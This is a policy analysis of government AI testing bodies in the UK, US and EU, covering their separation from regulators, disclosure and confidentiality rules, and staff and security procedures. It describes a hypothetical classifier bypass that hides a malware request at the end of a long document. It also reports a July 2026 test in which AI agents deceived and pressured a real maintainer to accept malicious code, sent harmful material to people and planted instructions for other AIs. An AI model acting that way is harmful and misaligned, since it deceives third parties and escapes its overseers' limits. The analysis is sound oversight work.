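Separation also stops testers from judging their own rules. If one office chooses a danger threshold, designs the test for it and decides who has passed, nobody involved has much reason to admit that the threshold was wrong. A combined body could reduce the problem by giving these tasks to different teams, but the teams would still share a director whose reputation depended on all their work.

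### The case for combination

Supporters of combining the two roles point out that a body with enforcement powers can insist on seeing a model. This is a good argument for giving the tester a legal right of access, but it can have that right without becoming a regulator. The human rights committee would require developers to submit models to AISI and leave bans to another body. A court or a separate regulator could penalise a developer that refused.

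Speed is a more serious concern. Under the Commons committee's plan, AISI would have to explain its findings to a regulator, whose staff would then have to compare them with limits set by ministers. Each step takes time, and a developer may be planning to launch within days. A combined body could act on the test result directly.

Joint working would shorten the delay, because the regulator's staff could follow AISI's tests as they happened and prepare a decision before the final report. But the developer would be somewhat less candid, knowing that the enforcers were watching. Parliament would have to decide how much candour to give up for a faster decision.

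The best argument for combining testing and regulation in one body is that findings should have consequences. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and companies have released the models anyway. Supporters of a combined body see this as proof that testing without authority does not work.

The same record also shows why enforcement cannot follow automatically from a test. If every major gap led to a ban, Britain would have no leading models. Someone has to decide which gaps are tolerable, given the model's uses and what attackers can already do with its competitors. Technical expertise is relevant to that decision but not enough to settle it, so the Commons committee is right to give it to ministers. The committee's plan still needs the regulator, because if no one enforced the limits, AISI's test results would have no more force than they do today.

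### What crash investigators can teach AI testers

American aviation separates investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. A 1974 act made the NTSB independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA. Investigators may have to conclude that the FAA's rules or inspections contributed to a crash, which is hard to do when both agencies belong to the same department.

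The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, but it can subpoena witnesses and documents, as NIST can after a building collapse. The transportation secretary must answer each NTSB recommendation to the department in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A similar duty to answer AISI's findings would be a modest reform, since ministers or a regulator would still make the decision but would have to explain it.

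Separating the tester from the regulator can delay action on known dangers. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the NTSB recommended within months that the FAA reduce flammable vapour in aircraft tanks. The FAA issued the main rule requiring this in 2008. It had to consider the cost and whether the technology was practical, which investigators can largely leave to others, but passengers flew for almost 12 years with a danger the government knew about.

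The parallel works best for incidents that have already happened, such as the Hugging Face attack. The British government's October amendment is meant to help explain such incidents, and AISI could do this without becoming a regulator.

The comparison with crash investigations fails when the product is still unreleased. A crash leaves no doubt that something went wrong, whereas a test before release produces a forecast, which the developer can dispute. Investigators can also spend a year or more on a crash, far longer than most developers will delay a launch.

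Aviation combines pre-release testing with regulation. The FAA must certify the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, so the NTSB is a poor precedent for keeping pre-deployment testing separate from the regulator. But the FAA's record does not clearly support combining the two roles either. The agency's legal authority did not make up for delegating much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

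If Parliament keeps AISI separate from the regulator, AISI will need a faster response from it than the NTSB gets from the FAA. A regulator with 90 days to reply might answer AISI long after the model had gone on sale. The law could instead pause a release for two weeks whenever AISI reported that a model had crossed a limit set by ministers, and require the regulator to decide in that time. A false alarm would delay the developer by two weeks. A longer pause would be easy to justify for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it once it is released.

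## What must be reported, what may be published and what stays secret

A testing body can disclose its findings by reporting to the legislature, publishing them or answering freedom-of-information requests. Confidentiality rules limit all three to protect companies' secrets and national security. H.R. 9363, the House bill to charter the American center, has clauses on each of these subjects.

### The annual report to Congress

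The version of the bill that the House Science Committee approved would require the commerce secretary to report every year to that committee and to the Senate Commerce Committee. The report would cover:

- the center's budget, goals, priorities and measures of success;
- its consultations with other agencies;
- gaps in its staffing;
- how American AI systems compare with those of foreign adversaries;
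- new capabilities that could affect national or economic security, including plausible future ones.

The list does not include evaluation results. The secretary would have to tell Congress how the center measures its success, but not how many models it tested, which safeguards failed or how the developers responded. The parts on foreign competition and new capabilities would presumably draw on evaluations, but the secretary could write both in general terms.

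Making the secretary the author also matters, because a political appointee would control what Congress reads. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), gave the job to the center's director.

The report would arrive too late to serve as a warning. The deadline falls 90 days after the president submits a budget, which normally means early May, so Congress might not learn of a failure discovered in June until 11 months later. The first report is due for fiscal 2027, and the president's budget for that year was due in February 2026. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first deadline would already have passed.

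Britain and the EU require even less regular reporting. No law obliges AISI to report to Parliament, although the Cabinet Office publishes an annual report on the whole department. The AI Act requires the Commission to report to the European Parliament and the member states by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

### What the American center could publish

Under the U.S. House bill, the director "may" publish an evaluation if the director thinks it appropriate. The 16 June draft required the center to publish standards and guidelines, but the committee's version dropped that duty. The center would now have to publish only its definition of the AI systems it covers.

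The permission to publish refers to one paragraph of the director's duties, which covers evaluations of American and adversary systems, security flaws and any other relevant system. The duty to test safeguards and the process for voluntary agreements are in separate paragraphs, so a developer could argue that the director may not publish a test carried out under an agreement. This is probably wrong, since a test of an American model falls under the paragraph on evaluations however the center got access, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

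Publications would have to go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, as far as the director considers this practical. This review can catch mistakes and gives scientists some protection against a superior who wants to soften a finding, but it does not help if the director decides to publish nothing.

### What the bill would keep confidential

The bill exempts information that a company gives the director from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. It also forbids making the information public without the company's consent, and bars any federal, state, local or tribal government from using it to regulate the company's related activities. The three amendments that the committee accepted do not change these clauses.

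FOIA already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly, so it covers most of what a developer would hand over in confidence. But an agency that relies on it must also foresee harm from disclosure, and a requester can challenge that judgment in court. The bill instead uses the exemption for information that another statute protects, so the agency would not have to defend a prediction of harm.

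The confidentiality protection might not last, because the bill's sunset clause would end the whole section after five years. A developer could then cite a 2003 federal appeals court decision that let the Commerce Department keep export-licence records secret although the statute protecting them had lapsed. It would be safer to state in the bill that the protection continues after the center's charter ends.

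The ban on regulatory use is the most unusual of the three protections, and it fits poorly with what the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, wants from the center. At a hearing before he introduced the bill, he called model evaluation essential to building a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that supervise particular industries, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Those agencies could learn from the center's methods and general findings, but they could not use a developer's documents against that developer.

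The committee also removed a clause from the June draft that preserved existing duties to report information to governments. If a state law requires a developer to report an accident it has already described to the center, the state is presumably still entitled to its own report. Without the clause, however, the developer can more easily argue that the state cannot act on the information.

### A failed safeguard under the House bill

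Suppose the center tests an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. The developer gives the testers an internal memo explaining that its classifier reads only the first part of a long request. The testers hide a request for malware at the end of a long document, and the model complies in 70 of 100 attempts. In their report, they give this score and use the memo to explain why the classifier failed.

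The developer would learn the result under its agreement with the center. The bill restricts publication and regulatory use but not sharing between agencies, so the information could also be shared widely within the government. The director must consult the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community, among others, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The NSA could therefore receive both the score and the memo.

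Congress might not hear about either. The annual report covers new capabilities, and a failed safeguard may not count as one. A committee could ask for the testers' report, and the center could not cite FOIA to refuse, because the act's exemptions do not apply to Congress.

The director could publish the score without the developer's consent, since the center's own staff produced it. Publishing the explanation would require consent because it comes from the memo. If the testers found the flaw again without the memo, for example by trying requests of different lengths, they could publish their own evidence of it without consent.

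A developer might argue that the model itself is information it "provided", so publishing any result from testing the model requires the developer's consent. The bill does not settle this. If a court agreed with the developer, the director could publish almost nothing about an unreleased model without permission.

A journalist who made a FOIA request would not get the memo. The center would have to consider the score separately, because FOIA requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from exempt material. It could still withhold the score if officials had classified it, or if another exemption applied.

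A regulator could act on the score but not on the memo, and might struggle to prove its case without the explanation. The ban might even bind the Commerce Department. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick had based his June export restrictions on a document that Anthropic gave the center, Anthropic could have argued that he was using it to regulate the company. The warning actually came from researchers at Amazon, so the ban would not have protected Anthropic.

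The bill also lets the director share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in foreign adversaries. Transformer reports that CAISI and AISI already have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. The bill's list of those that may not use the information to regulate omits foreign governments. If the director sent the memo to a foreign institute, a regulator there could use it against the developer, though American regulators could not. A careful developer would want its agreement with the center to rule this out.

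### The same finding in Britain

No British statute requires AISI to publish the finding or forbids regulators to use it. But judge-made law on confidential information limits what AISI may do with the memo, as would any contract with the developer. AISI could tell ministers or the National Cyber Security Centre about the score, but whether it could pass on the memo would depend on the purpose for which the developer supplied it.

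AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. The department normally has 20 working days to answer a request. It could withhold the memo under section 41, which protects information that someone else supplied in confidence. The department does not have to weigh the public interest separately to use this exemption, although the law of confidence itself allows disclosure when the public interest in it is strong enough.

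Section 41 would not directly protect the score, because AISI produced the score itself. The department could instead argue that release would harm the developer's commercial interests (section 43), help criminals (section 31) or endanger national security (section 24). Under each section, it must weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in disclosure. The argument about criminals would be strong in the week of the test but much weaker once the developer had repaired the classifier.

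Section 23 exempts information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, so it could remove the need for any such weighing if GCHQ had helped with the test. Because AISI has a partnership with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, people cannot obtain information about some of AISI's work through ordinary requests. A requester who thinks the department has used any exemption wrongly can complain to the independent information regulator and then go to a tribunal.

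A statutory charter could accidentally make AISI more secretive. The British act applies mainly to bodies on a list, which includes government departments but might not include a new statutory body. When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) by statute in 2022 to fund ambitious science, it left ARIA off the list. Ministers said that answering information requests would burden a small organisation that needed to move quickly. Critics replied that DARPA, the American defence research agency that ARIA was modelled on, has to answer requests under US law.

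ARIA still has to send Parliament an annual report and audited accounts, and people can ask government departments for the records they hold about it. But people have no right under the act to ask ARIA itself for records. If Parliament made AISI a separate legal body, the drafters would have to add it to the act's list to preserve the public's current access. The argument for ARIA's exemption would be weak in AISI's case, because AISI already answers requests through its department and the act's existing exemptions cover its sensitive work.

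### The same finding in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They must protect trade secrets and source code, public and national security, and the effectiveness of investigations. The rule also covers outside experts who evaluate a model for the AI Office. It allows disclosure where EU trade secrets law permits it, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

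The same article allows authorities to request only the data they strictly need, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

Article 78 restricts disclosure but does not stop the AI Office from using a provider's documents against that provider. If the office received the memo during an inquiry, it could cite the memo in a request for changes or a decision to impose a fine. Sharing a document with the AI Office is therefore riskier for a provider than sharing it with the American center, although the provider has less freedom to refuse the AI Office.

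The article still allows the authorities to issue warnings, so confidentiality need not prevent the Commission from issuing one in an emergency. It also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately.

A 2001 regulation lets EU citizens and residents request Commission documents. The Commission may refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. It would probably withhold the memo and the score while an inquiry was open. In competition cases, the Commission publishes its final decisions after removing business secrets. If it does the same for AI, the public could read about the failed safeguard, perhaps years after the test.

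| Who wants to know | United States, under the House bill | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other parts of the government | May receive the score and memo | May receive the score; confidence limits use of the memo | National authorities may receive both, in confidence |
| Regulators | May use the score but not the memo | May use the score; confidence limits use of the memo | The AI Office may use both |
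| The legislature | No automatic report; committees may ask | No automatic report; committees may ask | No automatic report; committees may ask |
| A member of the public who makes a request | Cannot get the memo; may get the score | Unlikely to get the memo; a public-interest test usually decides on the score | Unlikely to get either during an inquiry |
| Foreign testing bodies | May receive both, except in adversary countries | May receive the score; confidence limits sharing of the memo | Only regulators that have agreed to protect the information |

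### What the testing bodies have published

AISI's closest thing to a publication policy is its 2024 paper on its approach to evaluations. AISI planned to publish some results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, along with details of its methods. The paper sets no deadline for publication, and nobody outside the government can enforce it.

AISI's first results, in May 2024, identified the five models only by colours, so customers could not tell which one was safest. Later that year AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release but published the reports afterwards, about four weeks after the Sonnet launch and two weeks after the o1 launch.

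The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests covering more than 30 models. It described how capabilities and safeguards had changed across the field, but did not grade individual products. This gives a minister a better sense of where the technology is heading than a single test would, but it is less useful to a hospital choosing between two models. AISI also lets developers include some of its findings in the documents they publish with new models. Developers can leave findings out, so these documents cannot replace AISI's own reports.

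The American center's most detailed published criticism is of Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than the American models did.

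The House bill would reinforce this focus on Chinese models. The director would need no consent to publish test results for a downloaded Chinese model but could face a dispute over publishing results for an unreleased American one. Americans could therefore learn more about the flaws of Chinese models than about those of the models they use at work.

By May 2026 the public had seen reports on only a small fraction of CAISI's evaluations.

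### How CAISI came to stop publishing

The first sign of greater secrecy came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the Google, xAI and Microsoft agreements less than a week after posting it, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the executive order on early access.

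About a week after Trump signed the order on 2 June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to sources. They said CAISI continued to test models internally. Some saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over evaluation. OpenAI talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power.

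The explanation has become less convincing since the agencies appear to have finished the order's early-access framework by 31 July. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

The halt may not have been complete. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026), a House Select Committee on the CCP press release about a congressional letter, criticizes CAISI for leaving content manipulation out of its latest work on Chinese models, which implies that CAISI was still releasing something. NIST and CAISI also continued to publish guidance, such as the October practices on AI agents. The clearest loss is CAISI's assessments of unreleased American models, which nobody outside the government and the companies can replace.

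### What Congress asked, and what a lawsuit has produced

The earliest objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina. He wrote to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on 30 June about the reported halt (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that its work helps American companies build better models and benchmarks.

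A group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York asked the administration to explain how it assesses frontier models and limits access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Their letter, dated 3 August, went to six officials, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios (U.S. Senate, 2026).

Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick specifically about CAISI, asking why it had no permanent leader and why it had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Associated Press was probably referring to this letter when it reported that Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. The letter came from one member of the minority and was not a formal investigation, so Lutnick could ignore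 it without legal consequences. No public answer is known. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center in November.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request on 7 August and then sued four agencies, including the Commerce Department, for the text of the early-access framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the reviews. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the suit as a way to enforce that request. A White House spokesperson told TechRadar that the government would not "broadcast" even unclassified information to everyone (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations*).

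The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would withhold all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and privileged or internal government communications.

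The last of these exemptions looks like a weak ground for withholding the framework itself. It mainly protects advice and drafts that officials exchange before a decision, whereas the framework appears to be a finished policy that the participating companies already know. The government would have a much stronger ground if the framework were properly classified. A judge can inspect the records privately and order the government to release any part it has wrongly withheld.

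The lawsuit concerns the rules for testing, not CAISI's test results. If the government can keep even the rules secret, a requester is unlikely to get the results quickly through FOIA. H.R. 9363 would not change this, because it neither requires the center to publish evaluations nor limits the government's use of existing exemptions.

### Reasons for keeping findings secret

The danger of misuse is the best reason to withhold a finding. In the failed safeguard example, anyone who knew that the classifier ignored the end of a long request could repeat the attack. The score alone would help an attacker much less, although it might show which of several models was easiest to attack. Publishing test questions would also spoil them for later tests.

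Trade secrets deserve protection even when publishing them would not help criminals. A description of how a classifier works could save a competitor months of research. If testers published such documents, developers would hesitate to supply them, and the testers would understand the safeguards less well.

Developers might also stop cooperating with a body that embarrasses them. This is a reasonable worry for AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, which rely on consent, but the record suggests that companies can tolerate some publicity. AISI has publicly criticised their safeguards since 2024 and still received new models until the White House intervened in September 2026. OpenAI, whose o1 model both bodies had publicly assessed, defended CAISI when officials reduced its role. Developers would probably react less calmly to a report that made them lose a major launch or a large contract.

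### Reasons for publishing them

When a testing body says nothing about its tests, the developer can describe them without being contradicted. In the case of Fable, Anthropic reported praise from CAISI's researchers, but the public could not check whether they had also expressed reservations. The center's tests become more useful for marketing than for safety if developers can advertise good results while the center stays silent about bad ones.

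Publication also exposes a tester's mistakes. Outside researchers can notice that a benchmark has wrong answers, or that the testers gave one model more time than another. Reviewers with security clearance can catch some of these mistakes, but there are far fewer of these reviewers than outside researchers.

Critics of the center's closer ties to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, according to the Associated Press (AP). Publishing reports regularly would make this harder, because people would notice if one were missing or unusually gentle. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the AP that decisions about AI safety have "immense public consequence" and that the government should explain them publicly.

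These arguments are much stronger for publishing the result and the government's reasoning than for publishing the method of attack. The public needs to know that a safeguard failed in 70 of 100 attempts and whether the developer repaired it, but very few people need the prompt that defeated the safeguard.

### Ways to publish part of a finding

A testing body could delay publication until the developer has had time to fix the problem. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give the company 90 days before describing it publicly. For AI models, publishing after 90 days may be too late to help customers, because the developer may have replaced the model by then. A body could publish the score at launch and the technical explanation after the repair, or after 90 days if the developer has done nothing.

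Under the House bill, any explanation that relied on a developer's documents would still need the developer's consent. The center could ask for this consent in its original agreement with the developer, before the results are known, because a developer that has seen a bad result has a strong reason to refuse.

Another solution, in the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, is to require the center's director to publish periodic reports summarising outside auditors' findings, with redactions to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. Combining results hides which company supplied what, but also which did badly. If three of ten models failed, readers would suspect all ten, and the developers of the other seven would get no credit for better safeguards.

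The draft would also let developers black out sensitive passages in their own reports, but they would have to describe what kind of information they had removed, give their reasons and keep the original text for at least five years. An investigator could later check whether the reasons were honest. This is a good rule, and the government could also apply it to the testing body, so that officials who removed a passage from an evaluation had to record their reasons.

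A flaw in the draft's confidentiality rules could hinder enforcement. The director could refer problems found in audits to the attorney general for enforcement. But the draft also protects information supplied by any "covered entity", a term that includes organisations able to evaluate advanced AI, and forbids governments to use that information to regulate the entity that supplied it. An auditor could be a covered entity, so a developer might claim that the government could not use its auditor's report against it. That claim should fail, because the ban applies only to regulating the supplier of the information, which here is the auditor. A sentence exempting audit reports would prevent the argument.

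The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for collecting reports of AI flaws and failures, and support a national database. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. Such a database could warn other developers about a type of attack without naming the company that reported it, but a voluntary programme would miss the flaws that companies prefer to hide.

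The simplest way to improve reporting to Congress would be to add evaluation results to the annual report, with sensitive details in a classified annex. The secretary could state how many models the center had tested, how many serious flaws it had found, how many of those the developers had fixed and how many reports it had decided not to publish. These totals would reveal no attack methods and few, if any, trade secrets. Congress could also have learned from them in 2026 whether CAISI had stopped testing or only stopped publishing, instead of relying on anonymous officials in the press.

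## Rules inside the testing body

A confidentiality law protects a developer's secrets only if the people who handle them follow it. A testing body therefore needs procedures for vetting staff, guarding models, approving dangerous tests and checking results. The general rules for public servants are available to anyone, but AISI and CAISI have published much less about their own procedures. Outsiders have to infer many of them from job advertisements and accounts of tests that went wrong.

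### Staff with ties to AI companies

Some of the testing bodies' senior staff used to work for the companies whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, one of AISI's first research directors, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024, had also worked at OpenAI.

A US criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids federal employees, including those who test AI systems, to work on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of a company with which the employee is negotiating or has arranged future employment. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

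An ethics regulation exempts small holdings, normally up to $15,000 in publicly traded shares when the matter concerns a specific company. A researcher with $10,000 of Microsoft shares could therefore help test a Microsoft model. The exemption does not cover unlisted companies, so a researcher with the same amount in a private AI start-up would have to sell the shares, stay out of the test or get a waiver. Shares in a competitor can cause the same problem, because a damaging report on one developer may help another. A separate rule normally keeps new employees away from matters involving a company they worked for in the past year.

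The restrictions after government service are looser. Section 207 permanently bars former employees from trying to influence the government on a company's behalf over a specific matter they worked on, but it does not stop a tester from joining a developer the day after evaluating its model. A serving employee who reveals a company's secrets can face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, and ordinary trade-secret law still applies after the employee leaves. But it is hard to prove that a former employee used what they remembered about a competitor's safeguards.

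AISI's staff are civil servants. The UK's Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare shares and other interests they could use their position to advance, and managers then decide how to handle any conflict. For up to two years after leaving, some staff need permission to take an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. Breaking these rules is not a crime, so they are enforced mainly through employment contracts and the risk to a person's reputation. There are no public figures on how many AISI testers own shares in AI companies or how often AISI has kept someone out of a test.

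Temporary fellows have a more obvious conflict. An engineer on a year's leave from a developer usually expects to go back, which would probably count as an arrangement for future employment under section 208. The engineer would then need a waiver to test the employer's models. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would add certifications and audits for fellows. The audits would probably help more, because a certification records only what the fellow chooses to disclose.

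Strict conflict-of-interest rules are harder on a small body than a large one. CAISSI has roughly 30 employees, so perhaps two or three of them fully understand a given danger. If one used to work for the developer and another owns its shares, the center may have to choose between a tester with a conflict and an inexperienced one. The same difficulty would arise with experts hired under the House bill's special hiring authority.

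### Security clearance and unreleased models

In its job advertisements, AISI has required the British government's basic staff check and strongly preferred people who can pass a counter-terrorism check. Some posts need a higher clearance. These checks help show whether someone is likely to leak secrets or give in to blackmail. A tester can pass them and still have a financial interest in the result, so clearance cannot replace rules on conflicts of interest.

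How testers must guard a model depends on where it runs. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, AISI received only a summary of the models' reasoning in its July cyber tests, through the developers' interface. This suggests that the developers kept the models on their own computers. If so, AISI had no model weights to protect, but it did have to protect the keys that let its staff use the models with some safeguards off.

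METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that attackers stole such a key in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. Two months later, attackers probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The stolen key worked only for public models, but a key stolen from AISI might have given access to a model that would help with cyber-attacks.

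OpenAI took stricter precautions when METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined its internal monitoring system in July and August. Each nonprofit sent one researcher. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. These terms protect secrets well but give the developer considerable control over the evaluators. The terms on which AISI and CAISI handle unreleased models are largely secret.

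### AISI's test of July 2026

The fullest public account of a government tester's internal procedures is AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes an accident during a test. AI agents were trying to solve security challenges on simulated networks, which testers call cyber ranges. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare an old range with a new one. It isolated the agents from its other systems but gave them open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

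On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour they stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and human experts. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the runs (about 8%).

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressured a real maintainer to accept it. Agents also sent harmful material to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems. One agent left accounts and messages that later agents found and used.

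The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Some actions had a limited effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly reached that environment. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

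The average of 8% hides a large difference between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also cannot tell when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about AISI's controls than about the models' willingness to knowingly deceive people.

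The agents reached the internet because AISI had let them, and none broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which they ran. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to solve the challenge, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

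OpenAI gave a different account of its model's two actions, saying the agent had used the internet in ways that the test instructions prohibited, according to Outlook Business' *Fake Identities, Malicious Code*. This seems to conflict with AISI's explanation that it had set no specific limits on internet use. If OpenAI is right, at least one agent ignored a clear rule, and better instructions alone would not have prevented its behaviour.

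The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. His criticism is fair, because AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. OpenAI had also disclosed on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action at AISI, that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cyber test.

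### Whom AISI told, and whether it had to

AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, before publishing its account. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and told the users the agents had approached. AISI also contacted other affected parties and investigated with Anthropic and OpenAI. It told the public on 4 August, a week after the alert.

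AISI cites no legal duty to do any of this, and British law does not clearly impose one. Data protection law can require an organisation to report a breach within 72 hours, but mainly when personal data it holds is lost or exposed. The existing network security regulations cover essential services and certain digital providers, not a government laboratory whose agent sends malicious code to strangers. AISI's contracts with the developers are secret, but they may have required it to tell the developers.

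A similar incident at CAISI would be more likely to fall under an existing reporting duty. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, US agencies must report security incidents to CISA and tell Congress about a major one within seven days. The act's definition of an incident includes violations of law and of acceptable-use policies, so it could cover an agent's attack on someone else's computer. The act does not give the person attacked a general right to be told.

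AISI acted quickly by the standards of 2026. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents caused a breach there. He adds that a false tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Mitiga sells protection against such incidents, but long delays do leave victims less time to limit the damage.

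### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs them.

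AISI staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these cyber tests. In its published accounts, AISI does not say who makes the decision or give the level of risk at which a test must stop. An outsider can infer that AISI has an approval process but cannot check whether staff followed it.

AISI also said it would work with METR on an independent review. METR knows the subject well and has examined similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But AISI chose the reviewer and was negotiating the scope, so the review cannot replace an inspection that AISI has no power to refuse. Scrutiny by Parliament and auditors could be more independent.

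### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices concerning "control incidents". The National Law Review explains that in a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The inclusion of implicit limits matters for AISI's case because AISI had not forbidden its agents to target real people.

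The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. This could make AISI's later runs difficult to classify. If an agent followed directions that an earlier agent had left online, a lawyer could argue that its instructions came from an adversarial source, even though the same test had produced both agents.

The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as CISA puts it in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That describes AISI and CAISSI as well as the companies. CAISSI drew on its own experience of testing models securely when it helped to write the practices, according to ExecutiveGov, but it has not shown publicly how far it follows them. They do not bind AISI, and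 AISI's test took place before they existed. Most of them would still fit it:

| Practice | Fit with a government tester | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit what agents can reach | Full | Open internet access |
| 2. Assess risks and prepare staff | Full | Relied on a risk judgement made for older models |
| 3. Monitor agents | Full | General security monitoring only |
| 4. Test and protect the monitors | Full | No monitor designed for the test |
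| 5. Preserve evidence | Partial; the developer may hold the weights and full reasoning | Reviewed all 122 runs with only summaries of the models' reasoning |
| 6. Shut down unwanted activity | Full | Stopped all runs within an hour of the alert |
| 7. Verify containment before restarting | Full, apart from advice on training | Paused the riskiest cyber tests |
| 8. Tell affected parties | Full | Told GitHub, its users and others |
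| 9. Tell the government | Partial; the tester is part of it | AISI is a government body |
| 10. Tell the public | Full, subject to secrecy rules | Published a partly redacted report after a week |

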